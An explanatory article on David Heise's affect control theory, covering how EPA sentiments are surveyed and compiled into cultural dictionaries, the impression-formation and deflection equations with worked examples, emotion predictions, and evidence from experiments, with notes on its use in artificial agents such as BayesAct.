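# Affect control theory and its use in artificial agents that act within human groups

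## What does affect control theory claim, and how are sentiments measured?

Affect control theory is a mathematical theory in sociology about how people behave towards one another and interpret what others do. The American sociologist David Heise (1937–2021) began work on it in the early 1970s. It mainly claims that members of a culture share feelings about kinds of people and kinds of action, and that they act, and interpret events, in ways that confirm those feelings. Computer scientists later used the theory as a basis for artificial agents. In *Affect Control Processes*, Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali (2013) recast it as BayesAct, a method by which a machine can choose its actions towards a person. Such an agent's standard of fitting conduct comes from surveys of how people feel about words, so that standard depends heavily on how researchers run the surveys.

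Hoey and colleagues give the example of a professor who yells at a student. Most observers would find this professor considerably less nice than professors in general, a bit less powerful and certainly more agitated. The event conflicts with their existing feelings about professors, students and yelling. Advising the student would have conflicted with those feelings much less. According to the theory, people constantly try to keep events consistent with such feelings. They expect professors to advise more than yell, and professors, who share the same feelings about their own role, mostly choose actions that suit it.

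The encyclopedia article *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation* describes three ways people try to make sense of an event that fits badly or put it right. Onlookers may reinterpret the act. If one person moves away from another, onlookers can see this as departing, escaping or deserting, and they settle on whichever seems most normal for those two people. Someone may also act to put matters right, as when a father tells a child who has disobeyed its mother to apologise. Failing that, people change their view of who is involved. For example, an employee cheating an employer makes sense once everyone regards the employee as a lawbreaker.

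The theory describes conduct that fits a role as a culture sees it, and that conduct need not be kind, because a culture may see a role as bad. In the same article, a judge who faces a proven crook looks for an act that confirms both the judge's power and the crook's badness, such as convicting or sentencing the crook. Someone who settles into the identity of a bully confirms it by bullying.

### Symbols, feelings and a thermostat

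Heise worked in the tradition of symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that explains social life by the meanings people attach to words, gestures and roles. In *Affect Control Theory*, Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup trace this tradition to George Herbert Mead, who argued that shared symbols let people take one another's roles and foresee one another's responses. Mead also thought that people act when something puts them out of balance with their surroundings. Charles Cooley contributed the "looking-glass self", the idea that people watch how they appear to others and feel pride or shame accordingly. Erving Goffman held that people manage the impressions they give in order to maintain the "face" that goes with their position. These ideas were hard to test with precision, because nobody had a unit for measuring meanings or how far someone was out of balance.

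Affect control theory measures sentiments on three dimensions that the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues identified in the 1950s. They found that these dimensions could represent Americans' reactions to a wide variety of concepts. Evaluation runs from bad to good, potency from weak to strong, and activity from quiet to lively. Each dimension combines many narrower judgements. People who find a thing useful also tend to find it good, beautiful and pleasant. A powerful person seems large and, metaphorically, deep, and a young person seems fast, noisy and bright. The dimensions are independent, so knowing that something is powerful does not help predict whether it is good.

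The three dimensions might have been a quirk of American English. Heise (2014), in *Cultural variations in sentiments*, recounts how Osgood's project ruled this out in 21 communities around the world:

1. Local people gave the adjectives that came to mind for 100 familiar concepts, such as mother, danger and thunder.
2. They paired the adjectives with opposites, which yielded 50 rating scales in each community's own language.
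3. Two hundred teenage boys in each community rated the 100 concepts on the 50 scales, and the researchers averaged their ratings.
4. The researchers put all 1,050 scales (50 from each of 21 communities) into one factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measures.

The same three dimensions of evaluation, potency and activity emerged again, and every community had scales belonging to each. The adjectives were native to each language, so translation from English cannot explain the result. It shows that people everywhere sort their feelings along the same dimensions, though cultures differ in where they place a given concept on them.

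Heise's own contribution was to combine this measuring system with the idea of a control system, which he took from William Powers's work on perception. A thermostat, the standard example, compares a room's temperature with a setting and adjusts the heating according to the difference. In *Social action as the control of affect*, the first published article on the theory, Heise (1977) treated shared feelings about identities as the setting. Events push people's momentary feelings away from this setting, and people then conceive and carry out new events that bring the feelings back. Unlike a thermostat, people in Heise's model can also change their own setting, which they do by redefining the situation when they cannot make sense of an event. Heise ends the article with the hope that simulations of this kind might one day guide changes in how groups function, or even help people set up social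 structures without precedent.

In affect control theory, an *identity* is a kind of person in a social situation, such as professor, mother or thief, as opposed to an individual's unique self. The same woman may be a professor at work and a mother at home, and people attach different feelings to each identity. An *EPA profile* is a set of three numbers that give the evaluation, potency and activity attached to a concept. The stable profile that a culture attaches to an identity or a behaviour is its *fundamental sentiment*. A particular event also creates *transient impressions* of the people and the act involved, which are EPA profiles too. *Deflection* is the gap between these impressions and the fundamental sentiments. *Overview*, a page on the theory's website, illustrates the distinction between impressions and sentiments with a mother who insults and demeans her child. An observer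 may think worse of this mother, but still feels the same about mothers in general and judges her by that standard.

A sentiment in this sense also differs from an emotion such as anger or embarrassment, which comes and goes with events. The sentiment about professors exists before anyone has yelled, and people who have never been angry with a professor share it.

### Rating a word

Surveys measure sentiments with Osgood's *semantic differential*. A respondent sees a concept, say "a professor", above a line with opposing adjectives at its ends, and marks the point that matches their feeling about it. The ends are "good, nice" and "bad, awful" for evaluation, "strong, big" and "weak, little" for potency, and "exciting, active" and "calm, passive" for activity. The midpoint is 0. The positions from the midpoint to each end are labelled slightly, quite, extremely and infinitely, which researchers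 code as 1, 2, 3 and 4.3, with negative values on the bad, weak or calm side. Scores therefore range from −4.3 to +4.3. A score of 1.7 on evaluation is just below "quite good".

To reduce errors, computer versions of the survey shuffle the order of the concepts. They also put the positive end of each scale on the left or right at random, so that a habit of clicking on one side cancels out. Behaviours appear in a frame such as "to warn someone", so that respondents think of an act that one person does to another.

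Researchers who measure sentiments choose respondents differently from opinion pollsters. In *Surveying Cultures*, Heise (2010) distinguishes surveys of populations from surveys of cultures. Pollsters want to know how people differ, so they drop questions that everyone answers alike, and they need a random sample because one person's answer reveals little about another's. Researchers studying a culture want to know what its members share, so one competent member's answer indicates what others would say, just as one speaker of a language can tell a visitor most of what other speakers would say about a word. They therefore treat respondents as informants and look for them where people maintain the culture. For the middle-class culture behind American commerce, education and medicine, that has mostly meant universities.

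Researchers average the ratings because they treat each one as the shared sentiment plus something personal to the rater. Heise counts even stable personal differences as error, and with enough raters these should cancel out. Earlier work in anthropology suggested that half a dozen expert informants can describe some norms clearly, while *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation* puts the number needed for a group sentiment at about thirty. Most of the large surveys have aimed for roughly 25 men and 25 women per concept. A rater can rate only about a hundred concepts in an hour, so a list of 1,500 requires at least 750 people.

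If individual ratings of a concept have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the mean of 50 ratings has a standard error of 1.5/√50, or about 0.2 points. A one-point difference between two concepts is then reliable, but a difference of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance.

Heise acknowledges the complaint that the samples are small and far from random, and replies that this complaint applies the standards of one kind of survey to another. The reply is partly fair, but it assumes the consensus it relies on. If half of a country admired evangelists and the other half despised them, the average would be near neutral and describe almost nobody, and a method that treats disagreement as error would not reveal the split. Researchers reduced this danger by choosing familiar, institutional concepts over controversial ones. Later studies have produced evidence on how far people agree.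 Students can also represent some parts of a culture better than others. Their feelings about professors come from daily contact, but few of them can have met many parolees.

### The dictionaries

Researchers publish the averaged ratings as dictionaries, which list an EPA profile for each concept. The entries are mostly identities, behaviours, modifiers (words such as "lazy" or "rich" that qualify an identity) and settings (places and occasions such as a classroom or a funeral). actdata's *EPA dictionary data* brings together 40 public datasets in one software package, and the Affect Control Theory Website's *Dictionaries of Affective Meanings* describes how researchers collected the older ones. The main general dictionaries, by the date of the ratings, are these:

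| Language and place | Date of ratings | Concepts | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Belfast | 1977 | 1,026 | 319 pupils at Catholic high schools |
| English, North Carolina | mostly 1977–78 | 2,106 | 1,225 undergraduates |
| English, Ontario | 1980–86 | 1,931 | 5,534 undergraduates for identities and behaviours, 1,260 for modifiers |
| German, Mannheim | 1989 | 804 | 520 students and school pupils |
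| Japanese, several universities | 1989–2002 | 1,894 | students, about 30 of each sex per concept |
| Chinese, Shanghai | 1991 or 1999–2000 | 1,146 | about 380 undergraduates |
| English, Indiana | 2002–03 | 1,500 | 1,027 undergraduates |
| German, nationwide | 2007 | 1,100 | 1,905 volunteers of all ages |
| English, several US samples | 2012–14 | 2,403 | 1,743 students and residents in two states, 2,615 online workers |
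| Arabic, Cairo | 2012–14 | 998 | 1,716 residents |
| Bengali, Calcutta | 2013 | 1,469 | 40 native speakers |
| Arabic, Rabat | 2014–15 | 998 | 1,546 residents |

The records are not always consistent. The entry for Shanghai gives both dates, and according to actdata, sources give different numbers of raters for Mannheim. Some of the data also took a lot of manual work to collect. Smith and colleagues (2005) describe how they gathered the Japanese ratings. Smith and Ike translated the survey program into Japanese, then back again as a check. The senior author would then reserve a university room with 30 to 40 computers, and colleagues there recruited about 30 men and 30 women from their classes. These students rated up to 150 concepts in a session, and their answers were saved on floppy disks.

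Some newer collections add languages or groups of words, such as the French and German dictionary that Williams announced on the theory's website, with 774 gendered identities among its 2,278 concepts. Others cover one field in depth. Freeland, Smith-Lovin and others had Americans rate all 650 occupational categories in the US census, and the psychologist Daniel Shank led a survey of 549 people about 59 roles, each performed by a human, a computer system or an artificial intelligence. Surveys like Shank's are directly relevant to artificial agents because people bring their sentiments about machines to their interactions with them. In one of the 40 datasets, a language model estimated all the profiles.

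Many datasets from 2015 onwards also include standard deviations, and some include each respondent's answers. This partly addresses the worry about averages, because users can check whether a concept's raters clustered around the mean or split into groups that disagreed.

### Professors and students in two countries

*Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that the Indiana dictionary gives professor the profile [1.7, 1.8, 0.5] and student the profile [1.8, 0.7, 1.2]. The American undergraduates who supplied the ratings felt both roles to be nearly "quite good", and the 0.1-point difference is well within the noise. The roles differ only in power, where the professor is 1.1 points higher, and in liveliness, where the student is 0.7 points higher.

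*Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Dialogues using Affect Control Theory* (2020) reports that in the Japanese ratings the professor's potency is again 1.8, but the student's falls to −0.21. The gap in power between the two is therefore about 2.0 points in Japan, against 1.1 in Indiana. Because the theory derives fitting behaviour from the profiles, it predicts different standards of conduct between professors and students in the two places, and an agent with the wrong dictionary would misjudge its standing relative to others. The comparison calls for some caution because the two surveys took place at different times and the Japanese word for "student" may not cover the same people as the English one, so part of the difference may come from translation.

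Even within one language, a profile means little unless its dictionary is named. The same 2020 paper gives "student" as [1.8, 0.7, 1.2] when introducing the theory and as [1.5, 0.3, 0.7] in a later example with a tutor, presumably because the two profiles come from different sets of ratings.

Other differences between cultures are starker. Students in the United States and Canada rated authorities such as employers as good, while German students rated them as bad. Small children are rated good in Western dictionaries and neutral in the Japanese one. To compare more cultures, Heise returned to Osgood's project, which had also collected ratings of 620 concepts from 40 teenage boys in each of 30 cultures. The project's data were lost after Osgood fell ill, but in 1978 Heise had bought a printout covering 17 of the cultures, which he scanned after retiring from teaching. For a typical concept,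 the distance between two cultures' profiles was 1.1 or 1.2, a little more than the step from "slightly" to "quite" on the rating scale. The largest distance, 5.0, was between German and Malay ratings of wine.

Heise calls the typical differences between cultures small. They are small compared with the distances between unrelated concepts, but look less so compared with the distances between social roles. By the same measure, the straight-line distance between profiles, professor and student are 1.3 apart in the Indiana dictionary. A typical difference between cultures is nearly as large, although this comparison is rough because the two surveys used somewhat different scales.

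The printout also shows that sentiments can differ as much within a country as between countries. White and Black Americans were slightly further apart (33.6 on Heise's overall measure) than white Americans and Germans (32.8). Neither geography nor religion accounted for the pattern across the 17 groups. The ratings date from the 1960s and come only from teenage boys, so they are weak evidence about the same groups today. They are still a reason to check whose sentiments a dictionary labelled "USA" contains.

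### What three numbers keep and what they lose

The advantage of such a drastic summary is that everything in a social scene has the same units. A professor, the act of yelling, a funeral and a bad mood all have positions in one space, and so do the impressions an event leaves. Robinson and colleagues see this as the feature that sets the theory apart from other forms of symbolic interactionism, because a researcher can subtract an impression from a sentiment to measure how far an event has moved the impression from the sentiment.

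The three numbers leave out most of what an ordinary dictionary would contain. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a winner and a hero, who feel much alike, although one has beaten others in a contest and the other has rescued someone. The same information is missing when numbers are turned back into words, usually by finding the listed concept with the nearest profile. In *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019), the profile [−1.0, 2.0, 2.0] leads to "politician", at [−0.9, 2.3, 1.5]. The match is close, since the squared differences (0.01, 0.09 and 0.25) add up to 0.35. But the three numbers describe only someone slightly bad, strong and lively, with no information about elections or office. In another dictionary, the nearest entry might be a different sort of person.

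To compensate for the meaning that sentiment profiles leave out, researchers have labeled many dictionary entries with codes for the institutions in which a word belongs, such as business, law, medicine or the family. Simulation software can use these codes to rule out, for example, a priest at a budget meeting. The codes narrow the choice of words but do not restore the missing meaning. A profile may indicate that a tutor's next act should be kind, fairly strong and calm, without indicating whether the tutor should explain fractions or suggest a break.

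The first number, evaluation, also loses information, though less obviously. It combines moral goodness with beauty, usefulness and pleasure, because people's judgements of these overlap. This is an advantage when describing how people feel about a professor or a crook. But if an agent uses the scores to choose its actions, a high score shows only that people like something, which may or may not be because they morally approve of it.

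## How does an event change impressions and shape what people do next?

Affect control theory breaks social life into small events, each with an actor, a behaviour and an object, the person acted on. In "The professor yells at the student", the student is the object. Each element has an EPA profile, so nine numbers describe the event before anyone reacts to it. Nine more, the transient values, describe how this professor, this yelling and this student seem afterwards. The theory predicts the transient values from the first nine numbers with *impression-formation equations*, one for each value.

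### Where the equations come from

Researchers estimate the equations from surveys. Heise's *Empirically Investigating Determinants of Normative Processes* describes and re-analyses the largest of these surveys, which the sociologist Lynn Smith-Lovin published in 1987. Students in North Carolina rated actors, behaviours and objects out of context, such as "athlete", "entertaining" and "teammate". Others read whole sentences, such as "an athlete is entertaining a teammate", and rated how the athlete, the act and the teammate seemed in that event. Fifty-five people rated the separate words and 44 rated the sentences, which gave 18 average ratings for each event, nine for the words out of context and nine for the same words in the sentence.

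The study covered 515 events. If each of the nine starting values can be high or low, there are 2⁹ = 512 types of event, and Smith-Lovin aimed to include one of each, plus three neutral ones. For each of the nine outcomes, a regression then finds the weights on the "before" ratings that best predict the "after" rating across all the events.

The analysis has 64 candidate terms: a constant, the nine ratings, 27 products of two ratings and 27 products of three. The products are included because the effect of an act can depend on who receives it. Analysts leave out products of two ratings of the same element, such as the actor's goodness times the actor's power, because this makes the predicted behaviour easy to calculate later.

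In Heise's re-analysis, the equations accounted for 61 to 84 per cent of the variance in the nine outcomes. This is a good fit, but only to average reactions, which are less noisy than any single onlooker's. Predictions about meek or very calm conduct have little data behind them, because only 8 per cent of the verbs had negative potency and 9 per cent negative activity, and none was more than slightly weak or slightly quiet.

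The small terms are less certain than the large ones. Heise compared two statistical methods for choosing the equations' terms, and each selected about three-quarters of the terms the other did. An analysis of a subset of 128 events recovered the main effects but missed about half of the terms found with all 515.

### One equation, worked by hand

Heise (2002), in *Using Interact*, prints the equation for how good an actor seems after an event, as estimated from American men's ratings. A, B and O stand for actor, behaviour and object, the small letters e, p and a for evaluation, potency and activity, and the prime marks the value after the event. Four of its terms have coefficients that round to zero. The rest can be grouped by the part of the act that they multiply:

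Ae′ = k₀ + k₁ Be + k₂ Bp + k₃ Ba

The four k's depend only on the actor and the object:

- k₀ = −0.25 + 0.44 Ae + 0.01 Aa + 0.02 Oe − 0.02 Op − 0.01 Oa + 0.01 Ae·Op + 0.02 Ap·Op − 0.01 Ap·Oa
- k₁ = 0.41 + 0.05 Ae + 0.01 Ap + 0.13 Oe − 0.06 Op + 0.03 Ae·Oe
- k₂ = −0.04 − 0.03 Ae − 0.06 Oe + 0.07 Op + 0.01 Oa + 0.02 Ae·Op − 0.02 Ap·Op + 0.02 Ap·Oa
- k₃ = −0.10 + 0.03 Op

How good an actor seems after an event depends mainly on how good the actor's identity seemed beforehand and how good the act is, which have the two largest coefficients (0.44 and 0.41).

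Suppose the professor from the Indiana dictionary, [1.7, 1.8, 0.5], commands the student, [1.8, 0.7, 1.2]. Hoey and colleagues give "command" the profile [−0.1, 1.3, 1.6]. For this professor and student, k₁, the weight on the goodness of the act, is:

0.41 + 0.05×1.7 + 0.01×1.8 + 0.13×1.8 − 0.06×0.7 + 0.03×1.7×1.8 = 0.797

Working out the other three k's in the same way shortens the whole equation to:

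Ae′ = 0.529 + 0.797 Be − 0.096 Bp − 0.079 Ba

For "command", this gives 0.529 − 0.080 − 0.125 − 0.126, or about 0.20. A professor who starts out nearly "quite good" seems close to neutral after issuing a command. "Suggest", with the profile [1.8, 1.4, 0.8], gives 1.76, almost the same as the professor's starting value.

Because of the product terms, the weight of 0.797 depends on how good the recipient is. If the recipient were as bad as students are good, with an evaluation of −1.8 and nothing else changed, the weight would fall to about 0.15. Each point of kindness would then add less than a fifth as much to the professor's goodness. Cruelty would also do less damage to it. An act with an evaluation of −2 takes 1.6 points off the professor's goodness if the victim is a good student, but only 0.3 if the victim is a bad person.

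Most of that change comes from the 0.13 Oe in k₁, which becomes 0.13 Be·Oe when multiplied by Be. Robinson and colleagues call this product the balance term, after the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory. It is positive when someone treats a good person well or a bad person badly, and negative when the act and recipient do not match. The term −0.06 Be·Op works similarly with power. It adds a little when someone shows mercy to the weak or stands up to the strong, and subtracts a little when someone flatters the powerful or hurts the weak.

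These effects differ between cultures, so an agent moved to another country may need new equations as well as a new dictionary. According to Heise's comparison of methods, the balance effect on the actor's goodness is half as strong in Germany as in the United States, and an analysis of Canadian data found none. *Affect Control Theories* (Kroska, Powell and colleagues, 2023) summarises Jun Zhao's work on ratings collected in Shanghai in 1999. In the American equations, being nice to a person of low standing stigmatises the actor, while in the Chinese ones it can improve the actor's image.

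Impressions carry over from one event to the next. The first event starts from the fundamental sentiments, and later events start from the impressions of the actor and object that the previous event left. A professor who has just issued a command therefore starts with an evaluation of 0.20 instead of 1.7. If nothing else had changed, the same friendly suggestion would now raise that evaluation only to 0.85. Returning to 1.7 in one step would take an act with an evaluation of about 3.1, beyond "extremely good", so the model predicts that people make amends with unusual kindness or over several rounds.

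### Deflection

As a formula, deflection is:

D = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − τᵢ)²

Here f stands for the nine fundamental sentiments and τ (tau) for the nine transient impressions. The weights w let some gaps count more than others, but researchers usually set them all to 1. Because the gaps are squared, one gap of two points then counts as much as four gaps of one point.

Heise's simulation program, Interact, gives these values for a policeman who stops a criminal:

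| Element | Fundamental sentiment | Transient impression | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| policeman | [0.65, 1.48, −0.01] | [0.03, 1.28, 0.23] | 0.48 |
| stop | [−0.04, 1.48, 0.27] | [−0.15, 1.35, 0.30] | 0.03 |
| criminal | [−1.93, −0.47, 1.00] | [−1.17, −0.65, 0.61] | 0.76 |

The total deflection is 1.27, which is low. Three-quarters of it comes from evaluation, because the policeman seems less good than policemen in general and the criminal seems less bad than criminals in general. Robinson and colleagues report a deflection of 2.0 for an employee who corrects a boss and 19.0 for a nurse who abandons a patient. According to Kroska and colleagues, events with high deflection should seem unlikely or uncanny.

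The shortened equation gives only one of the nine gaps, but it shows one reason why a professor who advises a student causes less deflection than one who yells. The first two rows below use published profiles, with "suggest" standing in for "advise". The third row assumes that yelling is as strong and lively as commanding but has an evaluation of −2.

| The professor's act | Professor's goodness afterwards | Squared gap from 1.7 |
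|---|---|---|
| suggests something to the student | 1.76 | less than 0.01 |
| commands the student | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| yells at the student (assumed profile) | −1.3 | 9.1 |

### Finding the act that fits best

People in the theory look for the act that keeps deflection lowest. To find it, the model treats the profile of the next act as an unknown, b, made up of three numbers. It holds the two identities fixed, along with the impressions that earlier events left. Each of the nine equations then shrinks to a constant plus a weighted sum of the three numbers in b, as the equation for the professor's goodness did. This works because no term multiplies two ratings of the behaviour together. In matrix form, the nine new impressions are

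τ′ = Hb + c

where H has nine rows and three columns of weights, and c holds the nine constants. In the professor's case the first row of H is (0.797, −0.096, −0.079) and the first entry of c is 0.529.

Deflection compares these impressions with the fundamental sentiments. For the actor and the object, those are the fixed profiles f_a and f_o. For the behaviour, the fundamental sentiment is b itself, since the act is what the calculation has to find. If H_a, H_b and H_o are the rows of H that concern the actor, the behaviour and the object, and c splits in the same way, the gaps are as follows (their signs do not matter, because deflection squares them):

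- actor: H_a b − (f_a − c_a)
- behaviour: (I − H_b) b − c_b, where I is the 3×3 identity matrix
- object: H_o b − (f_o − c_o)

Stacking the parts that multiply b gives a 9×3 matrix E, and stacking the parts that do not gives a list of nine numbers, g:

E = [H_a ; I − H_b ; H_o]  g = [f_a − c_a ; c_b ; f_o − c_o]

With all weights equal to 1, deflection is then D = |Eb − g|². This is an ordinary least-squares problem, the same kind of calculation that fits a straight line to a scatter of points. D is quadratic in b, so it forms a bowl with a single lowest point, provided the columns of E are independent. The slope of the bowl is 2Eᵀ(Eb − g), and setting it to zero gives

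b* = (EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀg

If the weights differ, one first multiplies each row of E and g by the square root of its weight. Heise derived this kind of solution in his 2007 book *Expressive Order*, and Hoey and colleagues show that their probabilistic model, BayesAct, reduces to it under the same assumptions.

An act's three values usually cannot close all nine gaps, so even the best act leaves some deflection. The predicted act is a compromise between the actor's identity, the object's identity and the act's meaning. In Robinson and colleagues' example, an employee's ideal act towards a boss is [1.84, 0.03, 0.74], which is close to agreeing with, obeying or speaking to the boss. If the employee has just corrected the boss, the ideal becomes [1.96, −0.37, 0.86], and the closest word is "admire". This predicted act is a little nicer and more deferential, to repair the slight. The boss's ideal response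 is [1.46, 1.34, −0.49], which suggests instructing, reassuring or counselling the employee.

### From a profile to a word

The formula produces a profile, which the program Interact turns into something a reader can recognise. Heise described the program in a 1978 monograph and kept developing it for decades. *INTERACT 2.1 (Beta)*, a page on the theory's website, links to his last version and to a successor. A user names the people's identities, and the program lists likely acts, emotions and new labels. It uses men's or women's ratings and equations, depending on the sex the user gives the person whose view it simulates.

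To name an act, Interact lists the behaviours in its dictionary that are closest to the ideal profile, nearest first, up to a cut-off distance. In Heise's example, a woman's friend is also a woman. The friend's ideal act has the profile [2.3, 1.3, 0.3], and "please" is only 0.35 away, at [2.06, 1.06, 0.21] in the ratings given by women.

That word is sensible, but if the user switches off the program's institutional filters, the list for the same two friends becomes hug, like, help, enjoy, marry, please, cheer, congratulate. Marrying someone *feels* much like pleasing or cheering them, so the profiles are close. Heise mentions a prediction that one person "buries" another and, in a university classroom, that a professor "blesses" a student. The filters remove the worst of these, but they let "bless" through. The words are only labels for a point in the space, so how odd or plausible a word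 sounds does not show whether the profile is right.

Heise tried the program on an incident from his own teaching. He had set a demanding paper and forgotten to explain how to print it. A student arrived late, complained about the printing and asked how much time the paper should take. Heise answered very quietly, "As much as it takes." To set the scene from the student's side, he entered two events: the professor "overworks" the student and then "stymies" him.

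After the first event, Interact still predicted fairly friendly acts from the student, such as debating with the professor or flattering him, because open hostility would have damaged both their good identities. After the second event, it ranked "challenge" first, which fits the student's question. For the professor's reply, the program listed "soothe", "consider", "calm" and "console" ahead of "caution", the word Heise thought fitted what the professor had done.

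The example illustrates how the model works, but it is weaker evidence that the model is right. Heise reports trying "hassle" and "discourage" before settling on "stymie", and he rejected "hassle" partly because it led the program away from what had happened. He also tried several versions of the earlier events, but "caution" never ranked first. He suspected errors in how the ratings or equations handle activity, a dimension on which the survey included few quiet behaviours. Controlled experiments, which fix the identities and events in advance, are a fairer test.

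### When no act will do

Some events leave so much deflection that nothing the actor does next can remove it. When a nurse abandons a patient, for example, Interact's dictionary contains no behaviour that would do so. The theory predicts that people will then change their view of what happened. The calculation is similar to the earlier one, but it holds the act fixed and solves for a different element.

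Robinson and colleagues first solve for the actor, to find what kind of person would abandon a patient, and get [−2.34, 0.00, −0.69], which is closest to "malcontent". They also solve for the behaviour, to find what a nurse might really have been doing, and get [2.02, 1.06, −0.17], or "accommodating", as if the patient had wanted to be left alone. An excuse from the nurse would have to persuade people to see the event in a similar way.

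Solving for the object identifies the kind of person who would deserve such treatment from a nurse. The result is [−1.59, 1.96, 5.85], and since the last value is beyond the scale's limit of 4.3, no such person can exist. The nearest identities are "outlaw", "gangster" and "mobster". In less extreme cases, the same calculation can lower the standing of a victim. Heise defends this prediction as accurate because people do look down on victims, however unjustly. This is a reason not to treat the theory's output as moral advice.

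Often an identity is too well established to replace. A professor with an office and a class to teach remains a professor after yelling at someone, so onlookers add a trait and decide that this is a *cruel professor*. A further set of equations predicts how a trait or mood combines with an identity. For evaluation, Heise gives:

Ce = −0.26 + 0.67 Me − 0.29 Mp − 0.11 Ma + 0.47 Ie − 0.02 Ip + 0.12 Me·Ie

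C is the combination, M the modifier and I the identity. With an assumed profile of [−2, 1, 1] for "cruel", a cruel professor would score about −1.6. The trait has the larger weight, so it lowers a good identity well below zero, and yelling now fits the person quite well. Interact runs these equations backwards. It calculates what sort of actor would suit the event, then looks for the modifier that turns the known identity into that actor. For example, an employee who corrects the boss becomes a "contemptuous employee".

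A new label or trait changes the standard by which people judge later events. Before people relabeled the professor, yelling was a lapse to be made up for with kindness. Once they settle on "cruel professor", they expect more of the same, and kindness would surprise them.

### Emotions

The theory treats an emotion as a signal to the self about how an event has turned out. The emotion depends on the transient impression of oneself and on the gap between that impression and the fundamental sentiment for one's identity. The equations for emotions come from the same modifier model, with emotion words in place of traits. For example, a professor's emotion is the word that, added to "professor", best describes the professor after the event.

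In the equation that Robinson and colleagues print for the pleasantness of an emotion, the transient evaluation has a weight of 1.722 and the fundamental one a weight of −0.871. Ignoring the smaller terms, they simplify this to:

pleasantness ≈ 2τ − f = τ + (τ − f)

People feel good when an event makes them look good, and even better when they look better than their identity led them to expect. By this rough rule, the professor's emotion scores about 1.8 for pleasantness after making a suggestion and about −1.3 after giving a command. For potency and activity, the rule is roughly 1.5τ − f, so the gap between the impression the event creates (τ) and the usual sentiment about the identity (f) matters more there.

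If events confirm a person's identity perfectly, the transient impression (τ) equals the fundamental sentiment (f), and the person feels the emotion characteristic of that identity. A minister, for example, would feel generous, compassionate and kind. But relationships limit how far anyone can confirm an identity, and the theory predicts that ministers dealing with sinners will often feel apprehensive or overwhelmed.

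In this model, deflection causes actions, not emotion. A novice may feel elated when an expert compliments them, but the compliment lifts them above a novice's usual standing, so the model predicts that they will next do something modest, which lowers it again. In another of Heise's examples, a woman feels sick at heart after her boyfriend argues with her and leaves, and a friend comforts her. The program predicts that she will amuse her friend, although she still feels melancholy, because a lively and pleasant act helps restore her usual self. A lasting mood, however, becomes part of the person's identity, as in "an angry father", and the person then acts in ways that maintain it.

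### Confirming a bad identity

Nothing in the formula for b* favours kindness. It looks for the act that keeps everyone in character, and the consequences are easy to see in the full equation for the actor's goodness. Take a villain with the profile [−2, 2, 0] who meets a good person with the profile [2, 0, 0], and consider acts that are neutral in potency and activity. The equation becomes

Ae′ = −1.09 + 0.47 Be

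A cruel act, with an evaluation of −2, leaves the villain at −2.03, which is almost perfectly in character. A neutral act leaves the villain at −1.09, which is too good for a villain. A kind act, at +2, raises the villain to −0.15 and adds 3.4 to the deflection. Only 0.44 of an actor's earlier evaluation carries over directly, so actors have to keep behaving in character to maintain an identity, whether it is bad or good. The full calculation also includes the victim, whose image suffers too, so the best act overall can differ from the one that best fits the villain alone.

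Heise illustrated this with *Dracula*. He entered the count as a "vampire" and Jonathan Harker, the young Englishman who visits him, as a "normal man". Interact predicted that Dracula would spurn, unnerve, repulse, confuse, disregard, vex, hoodwink or hinder his guest. After Dracula had unnerved Harker, the predictions changed to binding, obstructing and confining him. At about this point in the novel, Harker discovers that he is a prisoner in the castle. Heise knew the plot and chose which events to enter, so the match does not test the theory, but the direction of the predictions follows from the equations.

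The villain does not have to enjoy being cruel. The rough rule for emotions gives a pleasantness of −2 for someone who perfectly confirms an identity at −2. The model still predicts the cruel act, because a kind act would make the villain feel better but leave a larger gap between the villain's image and identity.

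## How well does the theory predict human behaviour?

In most tests of affect control theory, people judge or imagine events that a researcher has described in a sentence or a short story. In far fewer, researchers observe what people do to one another. A survey can cover a hundred pairings of identities and acts, while a staged encounter covers one or two. Robinson and colleagues, who ran several of the tests, consider the behavioural experiments the most compelling but acknowledge that these cover few situations. In both kinds of test, people have mostly responded in the direction the theory predicts. It is less clear how much the theory improves on simpler explanations, and people also draw on knowledge that EPA profiles leave out.

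### Judgements of described events

The broadest test concerns emotions. Heise and Cassandra Calhan asked students to imagine themselves in 128 situations, such as flattering a professor or hearing an evangelist condemn them, and to mark what they would feel on a chart of emotion words. The student was the actor in half of the situations and the object in the rest. Heise and Brian Weir later compared the students' choices with the theory's predictions. According to a summary by Robinson and colleagues, students usually chose an emotion close to the predicted one and rarely chose a distant one. This standard is fairly loose, since two emotions with similar profiles can mean different things to the person who has them.

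Other experiments used mock court cases. According to the theory, someone with a good identity who injures an innocent person, for example by driving drunk, should feel remorse, while someone with a bad identity should feel little emotion. An onlooker can therefore infer from an offender's emotion what kind of person the offender is. Students who read a confession or a victim's testimony made this inference. They thought better of remorseful offenders and gave them lighter sentences. The victim's distress also affected the students' sentences and sympathy.

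Even without the theory, one would expect leniency towards the remorseful. Robinson and Smith-Lovin obtained a less obvious result in 1999, when they varied how kind an act was and what the actor seemed to feel. Actors who did something kind without looking happy about it damaged their own image. The theory predicts this because it holds that a good person should feel happy when doing something kind.

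Critics can object that all these studies used descriptions of events, and that students may report what one is supposed to feel rather than what they would feel. The theory's defenders reply that people always respond to events through the labels they put on them, so imagining an event should arouse the same emotions as living through it. But this assumes part of what the tests are meant to establish. The objection is weaker if the theory is read as an account of a culture's norms, because reports of what one ought to feel are good evidence about norms, but predictions about how people act still need to be tested against what they do.

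### Observed behaviour

Robinson and Smith-Lovin provided some evidence in 1992. They selected undergraduates with either high or low social self-esteem, using a scale with many questions about self-presentation and public speaking. Each student read aloud a three-minute passage from the novel *Jonathan Livingston Seagull*, believing that two raters were judging the performance. The students received feedback from both raters, reported their emotions after the first rater's feedback, and chose which rater to deal with in the next part of the experiment.

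Praise made students feel good and criticism made them feel bad, whatever their self-esteem. But students with low self-esteem chose as a partner the rater who had confirmed their poor opinion of themselves, even though this felt unpleasant. If they had simply wanted pleasant company, they would have chosen the rater who praised them. The result supports the theory's claim that deflection, not emotion, drives action.

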